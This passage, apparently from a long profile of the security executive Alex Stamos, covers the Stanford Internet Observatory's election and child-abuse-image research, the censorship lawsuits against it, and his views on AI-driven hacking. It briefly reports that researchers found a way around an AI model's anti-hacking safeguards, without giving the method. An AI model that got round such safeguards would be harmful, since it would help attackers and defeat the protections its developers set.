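These numbers could be too high or too low. The software could not distinguish posts removed by a platform from posts deleted by their authors, and it could not detect when a platform showed a post to fewer people without disclosing it.

Access to data also affected what the analysts found. Twitter appeared in 77 percent of tickets and Facebook in 46 percent, but the partnership cautioned that both were easier to search than platforms such as Parler. It found less foreign interference than it had expected, with a foreign element in less than 1 percent of tickets. The accounts that most often spread the false stories belonged to partisan media, influencers and politicians, including President Trump. The project had been designed with the Russian campaign of 2016 in mind, but it ended up mostly studying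 what Americans said about their own election, which made a political fight over the project much more likely.

The Virality Project, a smaller effort, did similar work on COVID-19 vaccines for a few months around their introduction. DiResta wrote in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (2026) that it published briefings on popular rumours so that health officials could answer them, and sent few tickets to platforms. Claims about vaccines were harder to judge than claims about voting procedure, because election officials can usually say what the voting rules are, but the evidence on the vaccines was still developing.

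### Research on AI and child abuse images

In 2023 the Observatory published several studies of child sexual abuse material. Stamos wrote one with Thiel and DiResta about networks of Instagram accounts that sold such material. The two on generative AI were largely Thiel's work.

Thiel wrote the first, published in June, with Melissa Stroebel and Rebecca Portnoff of the child protection group Thorn. They found that image generators could and did produce abuse material. According to a passage quoted by The Blaze, they assumed the models did this by combining two things learned separately, such as what children look like and what sexual acts look like.

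Thiel tested that assumption in the second study, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), which he wrote alone. He examined LAION-5B, an index of about 5.8 billion online images and their captions that developers had used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. If the index contained abuse images, a model could have learned from them directly.

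Most American institutions may not legally view such images, even to check them. The researchers therefore relied on tools such as PhotoDNA, which turns an image into a digital fingerprint to compare with those of known abuse images, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. The work began around September, Thiel told Tech Policy Press. The team identified more than 3,200 suspected images, over 1,000 of which were later confirmed, according to DailyAI's *Stanford researchers identify illicit child imagery in the LAION dataset* (2023). The Canadian Centre for Child Protection and other groups helped with the review.

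That is about one suspected image in every 1.8 million. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) pointed out that the true number is probably higher, because fingerprint matching misses images that nobody has catalogued and the researchers examined only a small part of the data. The count proved that the material was in the index but did not measure how much those images had contributed to what the models produced, though the Observatory thought they probably had an influence.

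LAION, the non-profit that published the index, took its datasets offline. It told Fortune (2023) that it had a "zero tolerance policy for illegal content" and would make sure the datasets were safe before republishing them. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said it had filtered the LAION data before training and also blocked unsafe prompts and outputs.

### The censorship charge

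By the time Thiel's second study appeared, the Observatory was fighting accusations that it had helped the government censor Americans. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so a researcher may report a post to Twitter, and Twitter may delete it. A constitutional problem arises if officials coerce a platform into removing lawful speech, or use a private group to do it.

The critics said the Election Integrity Partnership was such a group. Shellenberger (2023), a journalist, testified to Congress that CISA had created it. Taibbi (2023), another journalist, called it "government censorship in a ski mask". Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Stanford and questioned its researchers. In November 2023, the committee's subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government published a 104-page report accusing the partnership of being part of a federal censorship operation.

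The critics' best evidence on the partnership's origin is an email of 31 July 2020. Graham Brookie, who led the Atlantic Council's team, wrote that the partners had set the project up "at the request of DHS/CISA" (DHS is the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department). The partnership replied that the idea came from the students and that lawyers in the Trump administration had reviewed and approved its work with CISA (Poynter, 2022). Both accounts may be partly right. Brookie wrote the email within a week of the launch and had no obvious reason to invent a request, and the partnership acknowledged consulting CISA beforehand. But a request for the project would not show that the agency told the partnership which posts to report.

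The tickets support Stanford on that question. The partners' analysts created 79 percent of them. Another 16 percent came from the Center for Internet Security, mostly on behalf of state and local election officials. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, an office that countered foreign propaganda, submitted 15 tickets. In August 2026 Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, cited these as proof of "censorship-by-proxy". DiResta replied in *The "GEC Files" Don't Show a Censorship Operation* (2026) that 13 of the 15 named a foreign state outlet or proxy, and that the analysts raised only nine with technology companies. Rogers had a stronger case on one ticket, which concerned leaked video calls among American activists and federal employees. The official who filed it wrote that they could not investigate further because Americans might be involved, but passed it on anyway.

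The critics' largest numbers are wrong. America First Legal, a conservative legal group, said the researchers had "tracked 22 million posts" as misinformation on Twitter, and others then claimed that 22 million tweets had been censored. The figure comes from a post-election count of tweets that mentioned the most popular rumours. The partnership had sent platforms fewer than 5,000 links.

DiResta also overstates her defence in places. She writes that the content that came down was "almost entirely" threats of violence, phishing and fake official accounts. The partnership's own report gives high removal rates for these, but only nine of its tickets concerned phishing, and about half of the links making unfounded claims about rejected ballots had disappeared too. A federal judge later found that the researchers had recommended removing some posts outright. So they asked companies to take down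 some political speech, and the companies sometimes acted after hearing from them. It is fair to ask whether a university should do that while in contact with federal agencies, even if it broke no law.

### The lawsuits

Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals made the broader charge in *Missouri v. Biden*, a suit against federal officials over their pressure on social media companies. On 4 July 2023, Judge Terry Doughty in Louisiana barred much of the government from communicating with the platforms about removing lawful posts. He wrote that the Observatory's partnership was designed to "get around" legal limits on the government, a remark he attributed to DiResta, who says she never made it. An appeals court narrowed the order and removed the part that concerned the Observatory.

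The Supreme Court threw out the rest in June 2024, when the case was called *Murthy v. Missouri*. It held, by six votes to three, that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. To get an order against future pressure, they had to show that the government had probably caused the platforms to restrict their posts and was likely to do so again. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that platforms had their own reasons to moderate content and that many of Doughty's factual findings appeared to be "clearly erroneous". Some researchers celebrated the decision as a vindication, but the Court did not rule on the merits, including whether any official had violated the First Amendment or where persuasion becomes coercion.

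The case ended in March 2026 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. By then the Trump administration was defending the suit and largely agreed with the plaintiffs. The decree forbids the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and CISA from threatening five platforms into suppressing the plaintiffs' lawful speech, DiResta explained in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish* (2026). It places no obligation on Stanford. The *Consent Decree* (2026) does not conclude that the government censored Americans. It refers to evidence of what the plaintiffs "characterize as a coordinated censorship operation" and states that it should not be read as an admission. Senator Eric Schmitt, who had brought the case as Missouri's attorney general, nevertheless announced in *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment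 Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) that the settlement "concludes" that the government censored Americans.

*Hines v. Stamos* was a lawsuit against the researchers themselves. America First Legal filed it on 2 May 2023 for Jill Hines, a Louisiana health activist, and Jim Hoft, founder of the website The Gateway Pundit, who were also plaintiffs in the Missouri case. The defendants included Stamos, DiResta, Stanford and the other partners. In December 2024 Doughty, who also presided over this case, refused to dismiss it and let the plaintiffs demand documents and testimony. America First Legal called the ruling a victory in a press release.

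Stamos and the other defendants argued that the platforms had applied their own policies and that no one at either project had worked with the government to pressure them. Doughty dismissed the case on 1 July 2026. Hines's content had appeared in a single ticket, which an analyst had marked as out of scope, and there was no evidence that the researchers had reported her to Facebook. Nineteen tickets involved The Gateway Pundit, but nothing connected them to Twitter's suspension of Hoft in February 2021. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026) quotes the ruling at length. The ruling carries more weight than a dismissal before any evidence was gathered, because the plaintiffs had spent more than a year gathering it and the judge had accepted much of their theory in 2023. But it covers only what happened to Hines and Hoft. Doughty also changed the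 dismissal to one "without prejudice", which leaves them free to sue again.

In a third case, *Dressen v. Flaherty*, people who said platforms had suppressed their posts about COVID-19 vaccines filed suit in Texas against federal officials and Stanford. A magistrate judge dismissed the suit in December 2025, finding no substantive allegation that the Stanford defendants had made any platform depart from its own rules. The legal scholar Eric Goldman noted in *COVID Jawboning Lawsuit Dismissed (For Now)* that a supervising judge still had to review the decision.

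### Did Stanford close it?

Stamos stepped down as director in November 2023, the month the House report came out. Stanford said he had stepped back "for personal reasons", while press reports said he had cited the toll of the political pressure. He also took a job at the security company SentinelOne that year.

In June 2024 Stanford let DiResta's contract lapse, and several other staff lost their jobs. The technology newsletter Platformer reported on 13 June that the university was dismantling the Observatory, and the Washington Post wrote in a headline the next day that the group "collapses under pressure". Stanford disputed this in its *Update on the Stanford Internet Observatory*, writing that it had "not shut down or dismantled SIO as a result of outside pressure". It said that the founding grants would soon run out and that Jeff Hancock, a professor who studies deception and online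 harm, was now in charge. It also said that the work on child safety would continue, along with the journal, the conference and a group of universities that share teaching materials on trust and safety.

The statement is accurate about money and what survived, but it understates how much changed. The Observatory had lost its founder and main fundraiser, its research manager, and its rapid monitoring of elections, which the partnership had last done in 2022. DiResta says Stanford shut it down because of lawsuits, subpoenas and political pressure. She lost her job as a result and is not neutral, but she also credits Stanford with spending millions of dollars on the legal defence. Both explanations can be true, because a research centre under subpoena and without its main fundraiser would have had trouble replacing its grants.

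Stamos kept teaching. His Stanford profile lists him as an adjunct lecturer in computer science who teaches Trust and Safety and an introduction to cybersecurity.

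## What has he done in the security industry since 2021?

### Zoom and Krebs Stamos Group

Stamos returned to consulting while still running the Observatory. In April 2020 he became an outside adviser to Zoom, whose daily meeting participants had risen from about 10 million in December to over 200 million in March as the pandemic kept people at home. Strangers were entering meetings to shout abuse. Zoom had also advertised end-to-end encryption for calls that it could decrypt, because it held the keys. The company had stopped work on new features for 90 days to deal with such problems, and it introduced real end-to-end encryption that October. Stamos was one of several consultants Zoom hired, so the repairs were not his work alone.

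In January 2021, Stamos opened a consultancy, Krebs Stamos Group, with Chris Krebs, who had been CISA's first director. After the 2020 presidential election, CISA published a statement in which election officials called the vote "the most secure in American history". Days later, President Trump fired Krebs for contradicting his claims of widespread fraud, including claims that voting machines had been hacked (Kahn, Fortune, 2026).

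Unlike iSEC Partners, which sold testing, the new firm advised executives on how to organise their security, recover from serious break-ins and prepare for hackers working for governments. Its first client, SolarWinds, needed help with all three.

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software helps businesses and government agencies monitor their networks. Hackers broke into the company and hid malicious code in Orion's updates. SolarWinds signed and distributed those updates, so customers' computers accepted them as genuine. Security experts advise installing updates promptly, and as many as 18,000 customers let the hackers in by installing one of these during 2020. The hackers then picked out about 100 companies and nine federal agencies to explore further. The security company FireEye discovered the operation in December 2020, after the same hackers broke into its own systems. The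 US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

### SentinelOne and the memorandum on Krebs

SentinelOne, which sells software that detects and stops attacks on computers, bought Krebs Stamos Group in November 2023 and made Stamos its chief trust officer. On 1 August 2024 it named him CISO, in charge of its security engineering and operations teams. This was his first job running a company's security since Facebook. A break-in at SentinelOne could have done damage well beyond the company. Ric Smith, its product and technology chief, pointed out that governments were attacking security providers to reach their customers, much as the SVR had used SolarWinds.

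Naraine noted in *Alex Stamos Named CISO at SentinelOne* that Stamos had by then become a prominent critic of Microsoft, which he accused of a "dangerous addiction to security revenue". He argued that Microsoft sells products that are not safe enough by default, then charges extra for the tools customers need to protect them. There is evidence for this. In 2023 Chinese hackers read American officials' email on Microsoft's servers, and the State Department noticed only because it paid for a more expensive plan with detailed activity logs. Microsoft then agreed to include more of those logs in its cheaper plans.

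Stamos was right to criticize Microsoft over the logs, but his criticism also served as marketing for his employer, SentinelOne, which competes with Microsoft for security customers and charges for security too. In the statement announcing his promotion, he said that "upselling security and misleading customers" had become normal at huge software companies, then praised SentinelOne.

On 9 April 2025 Trump signed a memorandum, *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*. It revoked Krebs's security clearance and ordered the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security to review his conduct in government. In it, Trump accused CISA under Krebs of suppressing conservative views, a charge critics had also made against the Observatory's election work. The memorandum also suspended the clearances of people at organisations associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne.

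SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances and that it did not expect a material effect on its business. Krebs resigned a week later to fight the order on his own. The memorandum does not name Stamos, who stayed at the company for another four months.

### Corridor and Cognition

In August 2025 Stamos joined Corridor, which had five employees, as CSO, and he remained a strategic adviser to SentinelOne. According to Axios' *Corridor raises $5.4M, hires Alex Stamos as security leader*, he had also invested in the company. He had met its founders, Jack Cable and Ashwin Ramaswami, when they were students at Stanford, and both had since worked at CISA. Corridor's product used AI to find vulnerabilities and to sort reports from outside researchers. It looked particularly for authorisation flaws, which let users see or do things that the software should reserve for others.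 Older tools often miss these flaws because they cannot determine who should have access to what.

He was still CSO in March 2026, but by June most reports called him chief product officer, a job that concerns what a company sells rather than how it protects itself.

He announced on 29 September 2026 that he was moving to Cognition, whose coding agent, Devin, writes and changes software on its own. Constantin (2026), in *‘Patch Tuesday will lead to Ransom Wednesday’*, gave his title as CISO and reported that he would defend the company and help it develop security products. On 28 October, Cable and Ramaswami (2026) wrote in *Corridor is Joining Cognition* that Corridor was joining the company too, and that they looked forward to working with "Alex Stamos, Cognition CSO, once again". CISO and CSO appear to be two titles for the same job. The Corridor announcement gave no terms for the deal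 and did not mention whether Stamos still owned part of Corridor when it joined Cognition.

### His argument about AI and security

Stamos built his case over about a year, starting with the code people were producing with AI. AI tools let people with no training write and release software. "These people have no idea how the software works," he told Axios in August 2025, so they cannot understand how someone might break it. In a test that supported his argument, the security company Veracode had more than 100 AI models complete a set of programming tasks, and nearly half of the results contained known security flaws.

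By March 2026 he was more worried about old code. In *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026), he said that AI companies had found thousands of vulnerabilities in existing software and lacked the staff to verify or fix them. Human reviewers had for years overlooked one in the core of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Stamos was not sure a human could have found it. Each new generation of models might find hundreds more in the same software.

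Much basic software is written in languages that leave the programmer to manage the computer's memory, where a small mistake can let an attacker take control. Few of its developers used formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program does what it should. Stamos thought it "quite possible" that none of this software was secure against machines so good at finding bugs. If so, somebody would have to rebuild it, "and nobody is doing that".

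An attacker who finds a flaw still needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw and gets past the computer's other protections. Stamos said in March that AI had not yet made the same leap in writing exploits, but might in six months to a year. He expected the skill to spread through open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Once Chinese open-weight models matched the American models of the time, he said, "every 19-year-old in St. Petersburg" would have the abilities of an elite researcher. A company can watch for abuse and cut off customers when its model runs on its own servers, but not when someone has downloaded the model.

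When he joined Cognition in September, Stamos added an economic argument. Constantin reported him writing that attackers would run open-weight models on cheap hardware at almost no cost. Defenders would have to pay retail prices for frontier models, the most capable ones available, while also fixing decades of old code. In his view, a public school district or a small community bank could not afford that. His slogan was "Patch Tuesday will lead to Ransom Wednesday". Patch Tuesday is the day each month when Microsoft releases its security fixes. A fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, which exposes every customer who has not yet installed it, and Stamos expected ransomware gangs to automate the remaining steps of an attack. He therefore thought someone had to make repair cheap quickly.

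Defenders can download open-weight models too, and many signers of a letter he organised in June said they already used such models for security audits. His argument therefore holds up better as a claim about labour than about prices. An attacker needs one working flaw in one organisation and loses little by failing, while a defender has to find the flaws that matter, repair them and check that nothing else has broken. A small bank would struggle to do that work even if the model were free.

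### The Fable 5 letter

The June letter concerned two models from the AI company Anthropic. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5, which shared its underlying model, was for vetted organisations. On 12 June 2026, days after their release, the US government used its export control powers to order Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals. DW reported that this included Anthropic's foreign employees. The company shut off both models for all users to ensure that it complied.

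Officials cited "national security concerns". Amazon's researchers had reported a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and Nolan (2026) writes in *The week that changed AI* that a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, set off the crackdown. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find too. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official gave another reason, saying the company had responded recklessly to the problem and lost the administration's trust. Politics may also have played a part. Kahn cited an unnamed source as saying it had not helped that Krebs vouched on social media for an outside expert's analysis that favoured Anthropic.

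On 14 June, Stamos led a group of security professionals in asking the government to lift the order and adopt an "open, scientific and transparent process" for judging AI risks. The signers of their letter included the chief executive of the security company Sophos and the CISO of Zoom. Reported counts differ because the letter stayed open for signatures. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* counted over 40 signers that evening, and Ortutay's (2026) *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* counted more than 100 the next day.

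The letter mainly argued that Fable was good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely good. It said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do the same work, and that Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones. Stamos told Axios that the White House had been alarmed by Fable's ability to write a proof of concept, a demonstration that a flaw is real. Attackers can build on one, but security teams need it to understand what they are fixing. Only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully automated attack. He called shutting down America's best models during a race to fix bugs "absolutely foolish".

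The two halves of this argument conflict. If other models were as good as Fable at the task in question, attackers gained little from it, but defenders also lost little when it went offline. The letter had a stronger case on Mythos 5, which had unusual abilities and which the order took away from organisations that Anthropic had already vetted. The letter also claimed that AI had been producing working exploits at superhuman levels "since last year", which is hard to reconcile with what Stamos had told Otto in March. Corridor's product depended on AI that could find vulnerabilities, so Stamos had a business reason to want good models on the market.

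In late June the government let a small group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the shutdown lasted 18 days. According to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026), Anthropic agreed in return to search for security risks and deal with them, to help draw up standards for later models, and to tell the government about malicious activity. Those terms address the official complaint about trust. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, did not say that the letter had changed his mind, and Anthropic had been negotiating with the administration throughout.

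### October 2026 and the case against alarm

The following autumn gave Stamos's warnings their first serious test. Researchers disclosed critical flaws in widely used software, including the programming language PHP, and a run of break-ins hit technology companies. Some people in the industry called it "Black October". Stamos described the month in an interview with The Verge's podcast Decoder, which Le Fil IA's *L'IA a bouleversé la cybersécurité* (2026), a machine-written French summary, recounts. Intruders broke into Fireworks, which runs AI models for other companies, and stole digital keys that got them into the AI coding company Cursor. From there they sent a malicious add-on to about 5,000 businesses. It was SolarWinds again, with one supplier's break-in opening the way to its customers. (Stamos was not a detached observer of this case. Cursor had been one of Corridor's early customers,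 and it competes with Cognition.)

He told Decoder that attackers now used AI to find a flaw and exploit it almost at once, leaving defenders hardly any time to respond. He expected a "dark age" while everyone adapted, but was not pessimistic about the long run. He compared the moment to the 1990s, when people connected everything to the internet before working out how to secure it. On 25 November he was the guest on *Should I take my money out of the bank?* (2026), an episode of the podcast Search Engine.

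The security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks defenders are in a better position than Stamos suggests. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) agreed with Stamos that restricting American models hurts defenders and that open-weight models trail the best models by only a few months. But he argued that defenders far outnumber attackers, own far more computing power, and can check their software with AI before they release it. He also argued that AI adds less to what skilled attackers can do, because they could already get into almost any organisation, and that AI had helped fraudsters write convincing messages for years without transforming crime.

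Saxe wrote in July, before the October attacks, which count against his confidence but do not settle the argument. SC Media UK reported in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* that by 26 October nobody had seen mass exploitation of the PHP flaws, which were the most feared. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reconsidered his support for open-weight models that month, yet thought the strain on emergency responders looked like "the system working". Much of the remaining disagreement is about which defenders to count. Defenders as a group have more computers and staff than attackers, as Saxe says, but the school district in Stamos's example cannot use them.

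Stamos is also less alarmist than his slogans suggest. In September, in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) interviewed security experts who rejected predictions that AI would hack everything and then take over. One of them, Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who runs threat intelligence at Stamos's former employer SentinelOne, wanted businesses to get on with strengthening their systems. Two weeks later, Stamos wrote much the same, saying that the problems "can be fixed" and that it was time "to get to work instead of freaking out".

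His employer, Cognition, sells that work. Its *Devin Security* (2026), published on 26 October, advertised a service that searches a customer's code for vulnerabilities, ranks them by potential damage, then writes and tests repairs, thousands at a time if necessary. The service's deepest scans run on Claude Mythos, from the family of models he had campaigned to free in June. Cognition promised hundreds of millions of dollars in credits for free scans and repairs, but the offer was for enterprise customers, so the school district and the community bank would still need help from someone else or a much lower price.

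Cognition has benefited commercially from the threat. On 3 December Cognition (2026) announced that investors had valued it at $78 billion, that about 20 percent of Devin sessions now involved security work, and that its security scans had grown fivefold in two months. The company did not report how many vulnerabilities Devin had repaired or how many of those repairs had lasted.
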